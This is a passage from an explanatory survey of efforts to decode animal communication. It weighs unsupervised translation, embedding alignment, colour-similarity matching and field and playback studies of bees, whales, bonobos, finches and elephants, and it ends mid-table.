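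It would be hard to know whether the method had worked. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that millions of fluent translations that stay consistent over time would be a good sign. But the method chooses translators for producing plausible English, so plausible English is weak evidence that it chose correctly. Like Juba and Sudan, they note that a conversation based on a wrong translation could seem natural to both sides. The result would be more convincing if the translations helped predict something that wasn't used to choose the translator, such as which way the whales will swim next.

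### Matching human languages and machine codes

Unsupervised translation has succeeded with human languages. In "Word Translation Without Parallel Data" (2017), Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues started with word embeddings for two languages, each learned from text in that language alone. Each vocabulary forms a cloud of points, and they looked for a rotation that would lay one cloud over the other. One program adjusted the rotation while a second classified points as rotated points from one language or original points from the other. Once the second program could hardly distinguish the two, the researchers used the closest pairs as a provisional dictionary and refined the rotation. The method's first choice was right for about 82% of test words from English to Spanish, but for only about a third from English to Chinese.

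Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić showed in 2018 that the method could easily fail. It translated almost no words correctly between English and Finnish or Estonian, whose words take many different endings. It could also fail between English and Spanish if the two sets of embeddings came from different kinds of text, such as an encyclopedia and medical documents. When the program started from words spelled identically in both languages, it translated more than a quarter of the Finnish test words correctly. Later that year, Mikel Artetxe and colleagues published a method that matched English and Finnish without using identical words, so the differences between the two languages did not make matching impossible. The dependence on similar subject matter is a greater concern for translating animal communication, because whale recordings and English text differ far more than an encyclopedia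 and medical documents do.

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to codes that neural networks had developed in signalling games. A sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols, and a receiver had to pick out the photograph from ten. The researchers trained a translation program on these messages and a separate set of English captions, without data on which messages and captions went together. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each translation with five captions that people had written for the photograph and kept the best score.

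| Where the other nine photographs came from | Receiver correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Nine different categories | 78% | 9.2 |
| The target's own category (other giraffes, for a giraffe) | 71% | 7.4 |
| Anywhere in the collection | 80% | 6.9 |
| The same broad group (a cow, for a giraffe) | 77% | 6.1 |
| Untrained networks, for comparison | 14% | 0.07 |

These scores are low, but the same system scored only 5.7 when it translated Chinese captions, of which it had fewer. Most translations captured the main subject of the photograph. Some added things that were not in it, such as a "mouse", possibly a computer mouse. A separate program that measures how well text fits an image gave the best set of translations 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for translations of the untrained networks' messages.

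Levy and colleagues suspect that in the game where all ten photographs showed the same kind of thing, the networks signalled simple features such as the camera angle, the background or the size of the object. A program that has learned to write captions will still tend to translate such a message into a sentence about an object, such as a giraffe. If the message was about a background common in photographs of giraffes, the sentence may suit the photograph anyway. Scoring the translations against captions for other photographs of giraffes would help to show how much the messages themselves contributed.

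The conditions also favoured translation, because the sender and receiver shared a vision network that had already learned to recognise objects, and the English captions described the same kind of photographs as the messages. Even so, codes from different runs of the same game were not interchangeable. If the message for a photograph translated well in one code, the message for that photograph in another code was no more likely to translate well.

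### Translating between embeddings

Matching works much better between two networks that have both learned from human text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that converts one network's text embeddings into another's by mapping both kinds into a shared space. Its training data never includes embeddings of the same text from both networks.

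The researchers tested vec2vec by converting a text's embedding from one network to another and checking whether the nearest embedding in the second network belonged to the same text. For one pair of networks, it did 95% of the time. There must have been about 8,000 candidates, since random guessing ranked the right text about 4,100th on average. A standard method for matching clouds of points never picked the right text, yet its conversions scored 0.85 on the usual measure of closeness, where 1 is a perfect match, and vec2vec's scored 0.87. Embeddings from one network tend to lie in the same general direction, so a conversion can be close to the right embedding and just as close to thousands of wrong ones. Anyone who claims to have matched two systems should therefore report how often the matching picks out the right item.

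This is strong evidence that networks with different designs can arrange human text similarly. An interpreter who understood one network's embeddings could use them to read another's, but a method for putting a network's activations into words would still need a starting point.

### Whether different networks converge on one structure

The success of vec2vec fits a broader idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text, because all of them are modelling the same reality. If they are right, and the same holds for animal minds, an interpreter could expect an unfamiliar mind's concepts to be arranged much like ours.

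Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed its nearest neighbours among the other pictures, using a vision network's embeddings. They did the same for its caption using a language model's embeddings, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The researchers said they did not know whether to call this strong agreement.

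Researchers still disagree about how to read such results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argued for a weaker, "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this argument depends on calibrating the scores to correct for chance agreement. After calibration, neighbour overlap still grew with network size, but a score that compares all the similarities at once mostly did not. Shi and colleagues found that the way the calibration treats the best-matching layers can cause this difference, so they consider it an open question whether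 the networks' overall arrangements of items converge.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the overall structure of the collection, but weakens as the test requires distances to match more exactly. An interpreter may not need exact distances. In the first village example, knowing each village's nearest neighbour would be enough to identify each one. Dean is nobody's nearest neighbour, its own nearest neighbour is Cole, Cole's is Beck, and Beck's is Ash.

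The strongest recent challenge concerns the source of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Untrained models scored 0.86 for similarity, on a scale up to 1, while trained models scored 0.61. Part of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their shared design. The models were also most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems that they failed to solve. The paper compares this to mammals, whose brains detect edges in similar ways early in vision but differ much more in how they use what they see.

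Networks probably still have something important in common, since the vec2vec results would be very hard to explain otherwise. But the networks in these comparisons learned from text that people wrote and, in some cases, photographs that people took. Their similarity could come from modelling reality or from modelling human records of it. A network trained only on bat echoes would be a better test of the original claim.

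### Matching colours between people who see differently

Colour vision provides a direct test of how a difference in the senses affects structure. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to rate how similar pairs of colours looked. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had difficulty with red and green. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, far too many for one person to rate, so the researchers combined the ratings of 128 people at a time to make a map of the colours for each group.

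They then removed the colour labels and tried to match one group's map to another's using Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. This method gives each possible matching a mismatch score. For the villages, the score is the sum of the squared differences between each distance on one list and the distance between the matched villages on the other. The correct matching in the first example scores 0. Swapping Ash and Beck makes four distances wrong by 1 kilometre each, so that matching scores 4. With 93 colours there are far too many matchings to try, so a program starts with a rough matching and improves it step by step. It can also divide a colour's match among several candidates. Because the program can get stuck, the researchers ran it 200 times for each pair of groups and kept the result with the lowest score, and they checked the labels only after that.

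| Groups compared | Correct colour matched | Correct colour among the top five | Correlation in an example pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% | |

Maps from the same kind of viewer could be matched, but maps from different kinds of viewer hardly could. The correlation in the last column, which compares the maps with the labels left on, makes this difference look much smaller. The two kinds of map looked similar overall, except that reds and greens lay close together on the colour-blind map, which seems to have been enough to disrupt the matching of all the colours. Kawakita and colleagues also found in simulations that maps with a correlation of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance, depending on how they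 differed.

People with typical vision and colour-blind people nevertheless talk to each other about colours without much trouble. They can look at the same tomato, a shared reference of the kind the experiment deliberately removed. Identically spelled words served as shared references between English and Finnish. An interpreter of an animal with different senses should therefore not rely on structure alone, even if the two structures are broadly similar. Knowing the meaning of a few signals from the circumstances could make the rest much easier to match.

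The same research group also compared people with language models. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), they gave GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 the 93 colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, and asked for similarity ratings. When they matched GPT-4's ratings with those of people with typical vision, 91% of the colours ended up in the right place. The figure for GPT-3.5 was 12%. GPT-4 matched colour-blind people no better than chance. (The 91% can't be compared directly with the 51% for two groups of people, because this study averaged the ratings of all 426 typical viewers and made its maps differently.)

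Two standard numerical models of colour matched people with typical vision only 4% and 5% of the time, so GPT-4 was not simply calculating distances from the codes with the obvious formulas. It more likely learned from what people write about colours, and most of those people have typical vision. Though given only text, it came closer to typical human judgements than colour-blind people did. This is encouraging for talking to language models about colours, but we can infer little from it about minds that did not learn from us.

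The matching also does not show that two people have the same experience when they see red. Philosophers have long imagined somebody whose colours are systematically swapped, so that tomatoes look to them as grass looks to everyone else. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects that such a person could have a colour map with the same structure as everyone else's. Kawakita and colleagues treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience, and they do not claim that GPT-4 experiences colour. They also compared only groups. Matching one person's colours with another's would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

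## Decoding animal signals by observing them in use

Interpreters usually find out what some of an animal's signals are about by watching animals use them and recording what is happening at the time. This works best when the interpreter can control the things the signals are about.

### Reading a bee's dance

The clearest success is still von Frisch's decoding of the honeybee's waggle dance. He marked individual bees with dots of paint and put out dishes of sugar water at places he chose. When a marked bee returned to the hive and danced, he knew where she had been, so he could move the dish and see what changed in the dance.

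On the vertical comb, the dancer runs straight ahead while waggling her body, circles back and runs again. Two features of the run indicate where the food is:

- The angle gives the direction. Straight up stands for the point on the horizon below the sun, so a run 40° to the right of vertical means 40° to the right of the sun.
- The duration gives the distance. A common rule of thumb is one second per kilometre, although the conversion varies with the colony and the landscape.

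Suppose the sun is at a compass bearing of 210°, roughly south-south-west, and a bee's runs point 40° to the right of vertical and last 1.5 seconds on average. The food is then at 210° + 40° = 250°, roughly west-south-west, and about 1.5 kilometres away. Later, when the sun has moved to 235°, a bee returning from the same flowers will dance only 15° to the right of vertical.

Runs within one dance can easily differ by 10°, which at 1.5 kilometres shifts the estimated location about 260 metres sideways. People who decode dances therefore average several runs. Margaret Couvillon, Roger Schürch and Francis Ratnieks decoded 5,484 dances this way for a 2014 study of which farmland bees preferred in the south of England.

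Von Frisch had watched the same dances in the 1920s and misread them. He thought bees did the waggle dance for pollen and a simpler round dance for nectar. But his dishes of sugar water stood close to the hive, while the pollen came from flowers further away. When he moved the sugar water further from the hive in the 1940s, the bees that collected it did the waggle dance too. Years of careful watching had not shown whether the dance depended on the kind of food or its distance, because the two had varied together.

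### Sperm whale codas

Nobody can choose what a sperm whale communicates about. Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. The biologist Shane Gero spent nearly 20 years recording two clans in the Caribbean and noting what the whales were doing. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Could Finally Let Us Talk with Animals*, he found that the whales seem to use certain codas to identify one another, and that young whales learn codas by repeating the ones they hear from adults.

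Pratyusha Sharma, Gero and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from one of these clans in "Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations" (2024). They described each coda by four features, all named after musical terms:

- Rhythm is the pattern of gaps between clicks, as shares of the coda's total length. Gaps of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 seconds make up 37.5%, 37.5%, 12.5% and 12.5% of a coda. The researchers found 18 rhythms.
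- Tempo is the total length, which is 0.8 seconds in this example. If every gap were half as long again, the coda would have the same rhythm but last 1.2 seconds. The codas fell into five tempos.
- Rubato is a gradual change in length from one coda to the next. Whales that were calling together tended to stretch or shorten their codas in step.
- Ornamentation is an extra click at the end of a coda. Ornamented codas were more common around changes in the exchange, such as a whale joining in or falling silent.

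Biologists had sorted this clan's codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues counted 143 combinations of the four features in frequent use. If all the patterns were equally common, 21 types could carry at most 4.4 bits of information per coda, and 143 combinations could carry about 7.2. (One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) These are upper limits, because different combinations may have the same meaning. An English speaker can vary the speed, loudness and pitch of "hello" in many combinations, but most of them are still greetings.

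Whales match each other's rubato, so they must be able to hear it. The evidence is weaker for the rhythm and tempo categories, because researchers sorted the codas into them and a whale might divide the codas differently. An interpreter can't learn what a coda is about from any of the four features.

Gašper Beguš and colleagues, in "Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas" (2025), studied the frequencies within the clicks, which earlier studies had mostly ignored in favour of timing. They found two main kinds of coda, one with a single strong band of frequencies in the range they examined and one with two, and named them after the vowels "a" and "i". In some codas, the bands moved up or down, as they do in the vowel of "ride". The comparison with human vowels reasonably describes the sound. Changing the vowel in "bit" can give "bat", a different word, but nobody has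 shown that the corresponding change in a coda makes any difference to a whale.

The Israeli news site ynet (2026) describes March 2026 studies of sperm whales' calling styles around a birth, when members of the group dived together and lifted the newborn to the surface to breathe. A birth is useful to an interpreter because people can recognise it without understanding any codas. But births are also crowded and exciting, so researchers would need to observe many more births, and other crowded and exciting occasions, to find out whether the calls reflect the birth, the crowding or the excitement.

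The same article reports that AI analysis has proved that codas work as a complex phonetic alphabet. This goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has found that codas form words the way letters do.

Animal signals may also develop language-like structure because of how they are learned. Simon Kirby, Kazuo Okanoya and colleagues (2026) found that the songs of Bengalese finches share statistical patterns with human language. BFHU's *Do Birds Learn Like Babies?* (2026) explains that the researchers attribute this to the way young birds learn songs from older ones, by picking up which sounds often occur together. Whales learn their codas too, so codas might develop some language-like patterns simply because each generation has to learn them, whatever they mean.

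### Bonobo call combinations

Observers on land can record much more of what happens around a call. For "Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos" (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend followed wild bonobos and collected data on 735 calls and call combinations from 30 animals. For each one, they filled in a checklist of 336 features, including what the caller was doing, what it did next, what was happening nearby and how any visible audience behaved. Of the 735 observations, 170 were combinations, defined as two calls within two seconds of each other.

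The checklist served as a stand-in for meaning. A statistical method called multiple correspondence analysis turned the checklists into a map on which calls given in similar circumstances lie close together. The average position of the calls of one type represented that type's meaning. The map included seven types of single call and 19 combinations.

A combination is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Berthet and colleagues required the two calls to differ in meaning, and the combination to have a meaning that differed from both but derived from them. They judged this from distances on the map. They also looked for combinations in which one call modifies the other, which they called nontrivial, and reported three in bonobos. "Terrible pianist" is nontrivial in this sense because "terrible" describes only the person's playing. "Bearded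 pianist" instead combines two separate facts, that the person has a beard and that they play the piano.

For example, the researchers interpreted a high hoot as "pay attention to me" and a low hoot as "I am excited". The two together seemed to mean "Pay attention to me, I am in distress." These English sentences are the researchers' summaries of the circumstances of each call, and a call that accompanies distress may not be about distress.

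Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, dispute the statistics. They generated 10,000 sets of data in which a coin toss decided every feature, so any relationship between a call and its circumstances was due to chance. Using the original analysis, they found at least one significant relationship in 34.5% of the sets, when they would have expected about 5%. When they kept the gaps in the original checklists and randomised only the filled-in answers, the figure rose to 84.3%.

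Some of this may come from how the simulations were scored, since a set counted as positive if any one of several comparisons was significant. Eight independent comparisons at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 34% of the time, unless the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. But this wouldn't explain the jump from 34.5% to 84.3%, so the gaps must matter. For instance, if bonobos often give a certain call from thick cover, observers will keep leaving the same boxes blank, and those calls will end up close together on the map.

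Wartel and colleagues then tested the real data by shuffling the names of the calls among the observations, redrawing the map and measuring how much of its total spread lay between call types. They gave each call type equal weight so that common calls would not dominate the map. The real data scored 0.121, and about 26% of 10,000 shuffles scored at least as high. They concluded that the study provides no statistically significant evidence of compositionality in bonobos.

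This is a serious problem for the original claim, but it doesn't show that bonobo calls lack compositional meaning. The test found no clear link between call types and circumstances, even though seven of the types were single calls, which biologists would expect to be used differently from one another. The test may be too weak to detect real differences in these data. Some combinations had only five observations, and equal weighting gives such a small sample as much influence as a large one. A shorter checklist, chosen in advance for its likely relevance to meaning, would make a better test.

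### What audio models learn

Computer programs can analyze far more recordings than people can. Researchers in Spain used one to identify and classify more than 127,000 calls of carrion crows and their chicks. They had thought that crows communicated mainly with loud calls over long distances, but ynet reports that most of the calls were quiet murmurs at close range. This finding required detecting the calls but not knowing what they meant.

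NatureLM-audio, a model from the nonprofit Earth Species Project, gives written answers to written questions about recordings. Its developers trained it on sounds paired with text, including human speech, music, and animal recordings labelled with species names and people's notes. It can identify species, describe recordings and sometimes recognise a species that was missing from its training data. If it labels a sound as an alarm call, it is using a category it learned from human descriptions, so it will tend to repeat any mistakes those descriptions contain about the calls.

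DolphinGemma works more like a language model. Google developed it with the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Wild Dolphin Project, which has studied Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985. A program converts the dolphins' sounds into tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token. It can continue a recording with new, dolphin-like sounds.

Language models also learn by predicting the next token, and people can hold conversations with them. Enough dolphin recordings might eventually produce a model that does the same for dolphins. But people find a language model useful because they already know English. If a model became perfectly fluent in dolphin sounds, human listeners still wouldn't know what any of them meant. Yovel and Rechavi make this their first obstacle in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*. They argue that AI can generate new animal signals, but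 that it is very hard to determine the context each signal belongs to, and that our human Umwelt will always bias our attempts.

Earth Species Project and McGill University developed ZF-AIM, a model trained on 1.5 million zebra finch calls that can exchange calls with live finches in real time. Earth Species Project's *Meet the Researchers Unlocking the Future of Animal Communication Research* (2026) presents the model as a way to study two-way communication, and reports that female finches adjust the timing and sound of their calls during natural exchanges. The model could help to show which changes in a call the birds respond to. But it could keep an exchange going without representing what the calls mean, just as a person can sometimes get through a phone call in an unfamiliar language by making agreeable sounds at the right moments.

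### Similar sounds and similar meanings

Many researchers first use a program to sort recordings into groups of similar sounds, a procedure called clustering, and then try to work out what each group means. The main objection is that the animals may not find the same sounds similar.

Suppose an animal has four calls: high and short, high and long, low and short, and low and long. A program will group the two high calls together if it gives more weight to pitch, or the two short calls if it gives more weight to length. Which grouping the animals use can't be determined from the recordings alone, because it depends on what they can hear and what they pay attention to.

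A clustering program will produce groups even when the sounds have no clear boundaries. *Embryonic Exposure to VPA Influences Chick Vocalisations* (2026) reports two "optimal" clusters of chick calls, one softer and shorter and the other louder and longer, but the calls formed a continuum on the researchers' map. The clusters' silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.262. A call with that score is about three-quarters as far, on average, from the other calls in its own group as from those in the other group. The two groups may still be convenient for comparing chicks, but they are poor evidence that a hen hears two kinds of call.

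In "The challenge of decoding animal communication using AI" (Mor Taub, Inbal Arnon and colleagues, 2026), Yovel's group tested clustering on toddlers' wordless sounds, because people can judge what these mean far better than what a bat's calls mean. The toddlers were recorded when they were in distress, calling a parent or asking for food. The researchers compared a standard acoustic method with two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech.

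The networks did better than the standard method, but their groups did not consistently match the situations. They sometimes put sounds with different messages together or separated sounds with the same message. Infobae's *IA y lenguaje animal* (2026) adds that none of the methods detected the growing urgency in a sequence of sounds, which human listeners pick up easily.

Hayadan's *״היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?״* (2026) points out that the study is short and uses few recordings. The study doesn't show that AI will always fail with animals. The three situations can also overlap, since a toddler who calls for a parent may want food, so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable.

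The sounds do seem to contain the necessary information. For *Listeners can extract meaning from non-linguistic infant vocalisations cross-culturally*, Kersken, Zuberbühler and Gomez (2017) recorded infants in Scotland and Uganda in five situations, such as protesting, giving an object and requesting food. Adults from both countries matched the sounds to the situations better than chance, whether or not they had experience with young children. A program that groups recordings by overall similarity can miss this information if the important difference is small compared with all the others.

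Clustering sometimes recovers categories that matter to listeners. Pagliarini et al. (2022) describe earlier work in which human speech sounds tended to fall into separate regions of an acoustic map by phonetic category. But phonetic categories are closely tied to sound, while words that sound alike, such as "cat" and "cap", can have unrelated meanings. An interpreter might therefore use clustering to look for a system's building blocks, then check them with the animals, but should not expect it to sort messages by meaning.

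In earlier research, Yovel's team filmed and recorded nearly two dozen Egyptian fruit bats for two and a half months, then adapted a voice-recognition program to link 15,000 sounds to events in the videos, such as squabbles over food or sleeping positions (Scientific American, *Squeak Squeak, Buzz Buzz*). The resulting paper, "Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior" (2016), reports that the program identified the context of a call about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four contexts.

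This avoids assuming that similar sounds have similar meanings, because the categories come from the videos. But people chose those categories when they watched the videos. The result also shows only that a program can use the sounds to tell the contexts apart. Another bat might ignore the differences the program uses and attend to who is calling or how angry the caller is.

### The dispute over decoding

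Several biologists who have spent their careers watching animals object to the idea of treating animal communication as a code to crack. *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026) relays their comments to *The Guardian*. Stephanie King, who studies dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, thinks that asking whether people will ever "speak dolphin" does the animals a disservice and pushes scientists towards premature claims. She adds that the meanings of dolphin sounds are still poorly understood, and that one reason is that people and dolphins don't process sound in the same way. Joyce Poole, an expert on African savanna elephants, calls the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky" and would be satisfied with understanding how elephants communicate with each other.

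Luke Rendell, who studies marine mammals, is more concerned that some organisations describe decoding as a matter of "when" rather than "if". He warns that similar overreach has damaged the field's credibility before. None of the three objects to using AI in research. King believes it could transform the field if researchers use it responsibly, but she still has her students match photographs of dolphin fins by hand because they notice details of behaviour as they work.

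The decoding projects accept much of this. *Using machine learning to decode animal communication*, a 2023 article by Rutz, Bronstein and colleagues, including Aza Raskin and Katherine Zacarian of Earth Species Project, lists the shortage of data, the validation of models and research ethics as problems to tackle now. The projects differ from the sceptics mainly in their expectations. *The code breakers*, the article's announcement from the University of St Andrews, where Rendell works, describes decoding as "coming within reach".

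Better tools have made it easier to find patterns, both in the crow study and among the bottlenose dolphins of Sarasota Bay, Florida. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) reports that Laela Sayigh's team searched more than a thousand hours of recordings of these dolphins and identified 20 whistles that several of them shared, in addition to the "signature" whistles with which individuals identify themselves. But to say "when, not if" is to assume that enough such patterns will lead to meanings. The bonobo study had hundreds of details about the circumstances of each call, and biologists still disagree about whether the bonobos' combinations of calls mean anything special.

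Fieldwork remains necessary even for researchers who prefer experiments. *Utterance evolution*, a review of how animals combine signals, points out that many calls occur only in natural conditions. For example, chimpanzees have a "hunt bark" that a captive chimpanzee with no monkeys to hunt may never give. An observer in the forest can record when chimpanzees give the bark, who is nearby and what they do next. The bark might mean that there are monkeys, invite others to join the hunt or express excitement, and all three readings fit as long as it occurs only with hunts. To distinguish between them, researchers have to find out what chimpanzees do when they hear the bark and there is no hunt.

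## Testing what signals mean to the animals that receive them

In a playback experiment, researchers present a recorded or synthetic signal to an animal and measure its response. For example, they can test what a hunt bark means to chimpanzees by playing them a recording of one. The signal is usually a sound, but researchers have also shown films of arm movements to cuttlefish.

A correlation between a call and its circumstances shows what a listener could learn from the call, but not that any listener does. A monkey that runs up a tree after a leopard call may have seen the leopard itself, or may be following its neighbours. In a playback experiment, researchers play a recorded call when there is no leopard and no other monkey is running, so the monkey has only the call to respond to.

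The monkey may still be reacting to something other than the call's meaning, since any sudden noise can make an animal look round. Researchers therefore also play a control sound that matches the test sound in everything except the feature they are testing. Ideally, it comes from the same caller and is played through the same hidden loudspeaker at the same volume. Somebody who doesn't know which sound the animal heard should score its response.

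Researchers also need many recordings of each call. If they play one leopard call and one eagle call to 20 monkeys, they have tested only two recordings, and the monkeys may be responding to a crackle in one of them. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the long-running disputes about playback, and adds that most loudspeakers are designed for human hearing, so a played call may lack parts that matter to the animal.

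### Vervet alarm calls

Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published the best-known playback experiment in 1980. They hid a loudspeaker near wild vervet monkeys in Amboseli, Kenya, and played recorded vervet alarm calls when no predator was around. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into the trees when they heard a leopard call, look up or run into the bushes when they heard an eagle call, and look down when they heard a snake call. Because the monkeys might have been judging only how frightened the caller was, the researchers also varied the length and loudness of the calls. The responses still depended mainly on the type of call.

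The experiment shows that the call alone can produce the right response, but it doesn't settle Dennett's question of whether the call is a description of the danger or an instruction to the listener. Vervets in a tree often ran down when they heard an eagle alarm call, so the call doesn't trigger one fixed movement. But the instruction "Get into the bushes" would fit monkeys in trees and on the ground equally well.

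In 1988, Cheney and Seyfarth published a test of whether monkeys treat two different-sounding calls as meaning the same thing. It relies on habituation, the tendency of animals to stop responding to something that keeps happening without consequences. Vervets give a call known as a "wrr" when they notice another group, and a harsher "chutter" when an encounter with another group turns aggressive. The test had three steps:

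1. The researchers played one monkey's chutter and measured how long the listener looked towards the loudspeaker.
2. The next day, they played the same monkey's wrr eight times, with no other group nearby, and the listener gradually stopped responding.
3. They then played the chutter again.

Listeners now responded much less to the chutter than they had the day before, although it sounds nothing like a wrr. They still responded if the chutter came from a different monkey. After hearing one monkey's false leopard calls, they still responded to its eagle calls. They seem to have learned that a particular monkey's calls about other groups were unreliable.

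However, a wrr and a chutter also warrant much the same response, while leopard and eagle calls warrant different ones. The listeners may have learned only that looking round was pointless when that monkey made either noise. The leopard version of the test also puts the animals at risk, because a monkey that has learned to ignore a neighbour's leopard call may ignore it when there is a leopard.

Later experiments replaced the second call with the sound of a predator or an object resembling one. Klaus Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999) studied Diana monkeys, whose females normally call when they hear an eagle shriek. Females that had heard a male's eagle alarm five minutes earlier called much less at the shriek, as though they already knew about the eagle. A male's leopard alarm did not have this effect. In an experiment published in 2018, Toshitaka Suzuki played a snake alarm to Japanese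 tits while he pulled a stick up a tree trunk on a string, so that it moved like a snake. The birds tended to approach the stick, but rarely did so when they heard other calls or when the stick moved differently. The snake alarm appears to make a tit look for something snake-like, which is hard to explain if the call only triggers an escape.

Such results have not settled the dispute over functional reference. Brandon Wheeler and Julia Fischer argued in 2012 that biologists should drop the term because listeners also rely on context. Two years later, Nicole Ducheminsky, Peter Henzi and Louise Barrett reported playbacks to large troops of vervets in South Africa, in which the monkeys often did not make the expected escape. Andrea Scarantino and Zanna Clay replied to Wheeler and Fischer in 2015 that a signal can refer to something even if listeners need context to interpret it. This seems right,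 since people also need context to tell whether "Duck!" is a warning or the name of a bird. But a dictionary of vervet calls would then have to describe the circumstances in which each entry applies.

### Zebra finches sorting their own calls

Playback usually requires a separate experiment for each kind of call. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* points out that after 65 years of research, biologists have used playback to assess fewer than half of the chimpanzee's call types and only one combination of calls. Julie Elie and Frédéric Theunissen of the University of California, Berkeley, tested a whole repertoire by having zebra finches sort the calls.

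Elie had followed zebra finches in Australia before she catalogued the calls of captive birds, noting what the caller and the listeners did each time. She counted 11 types. *Invariant neural responses for sensory categories revealed by the time-varying information* gives the uses of nine of them, to which the list below adds the tuck and the whine:

- Contact: the soft tet between birds that are close together, the loud distance call between birds that can't see each other, the nest call, and the young bird's long tonal call, which develops into the distance call.
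- Alarm: the thuk and the tuck.
- Conflict: the aggressive wsst and the distress call.
- Courtship: the male's song.
- Hunger: the young bird's begging call.
- Nesting: the whine, which mates use around the nest.

Robert Sanders, who reported on the work for the university, describes the task. A finch heard several hundred calls in random order, from a library of about 8,000 calls by more than 30 birds. Calls of one type, such as the thuk, earned it seeds, and it could peck a button to skip the others. Each type included calls from many different birds, so a finch couldn't succeed by learning to recognise one voice.

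*Categorical and semantic perception of the meaning of call types* (Elie, de Witasse-Thezy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the finches could distinguish and categorise every call type in the repertoire. Elie took this as the birds' agreement that "these are my words". But training can teach an animal categories it never used before. Pigeons, for example, have learned to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's for food, a distinction nobody thinks they make in the wild.

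The finches' mistakes are more informative, because nobody rewarded them for mixing up particular calls. The researchers had a program sort the calls by their acoustics, which showed how easily each type could be mistaken for another. *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* reports that they then compared the program's map of the calls with one based on the birds' choices. Calls with similar uses lay closer together on the birds' map than on the program's, though the two maps should have been much the same if the finches went by sound alone.

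Across the repertoire, Elie and colleagues found that zebra finches confused call types with similar uses, such as the tet and the distance call (both contact calls), more often than acoustic similarity would predict. The researchers concluded that the birds form a mental representation of what the calls mean.

Another explanation is that some of these calls sound more alike to a finch than the program's analysis indicated. *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire* describes an earlier study of finches' auditory neurons, whose responses matched the observed call types better than they matched purely acoustic groups. It warns that birds may perceive features the researchers did not measure. If a tet and a distance call share some quality that the program missed, finches in the sorting task could confuse them without considering what either is for.

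The calls might also have similar effects on the listener. A finch that hears a tet or a distance call often calls back. If both calls produce the same urge to answer, the finch may mix them up because they feel alike, without thinking of a companion it can't see. This would still be a kind of meaning, close to what Millikan attributes to a hen's food call, but it is less than Sanders suggests. He asks whether vervets picture a snake and says that for finches the answer seems to be yes. Testing whether a thuk makes a finch think of a predator would require an experiment like Suzuki's with the stick.

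Elie and Theunissen are now recording from finches' brains during the task. If the brain areas that first process sound already group the calls this way, the birds are probably hearing a similarity that the program did not detect. If the grouping appears only at later stages, the birds are more likely to be using what they know about the calls.

The study won the US$100,000 Coller Dolittle prize for 2026, according to Tel Aviv University's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* (2026). The university and the Jeremy Coller Foundation run the annual prize, along with a grand prize of $10 million in investment or $500,000 in cash. Entrants for the annual prize should use non-invasive methods, study communication in more than one context and show a measurable response to the signals they play. These criteria favour tests on receivers over studies that only analyse recordings.

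### Calls meant for one individual

*African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues, 2024) looked for something like names in the low rumbles of wild elephants in Kenya. The researchers had to work out which elephant each rumble was for. If an elephant was comforting a calf, for instance, they took the calf to be the receiver. They found 469 suitable rumbles, with 101 callers and 117 receivers, and trained a program to predict the receiver from the sound. To measure how well the program would do by chance, they repeated the training thousands of times with scrambled acoustic measurements.

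| Calls tested | Receiver correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All calls with a known caller | 27.5% | 8.0% |
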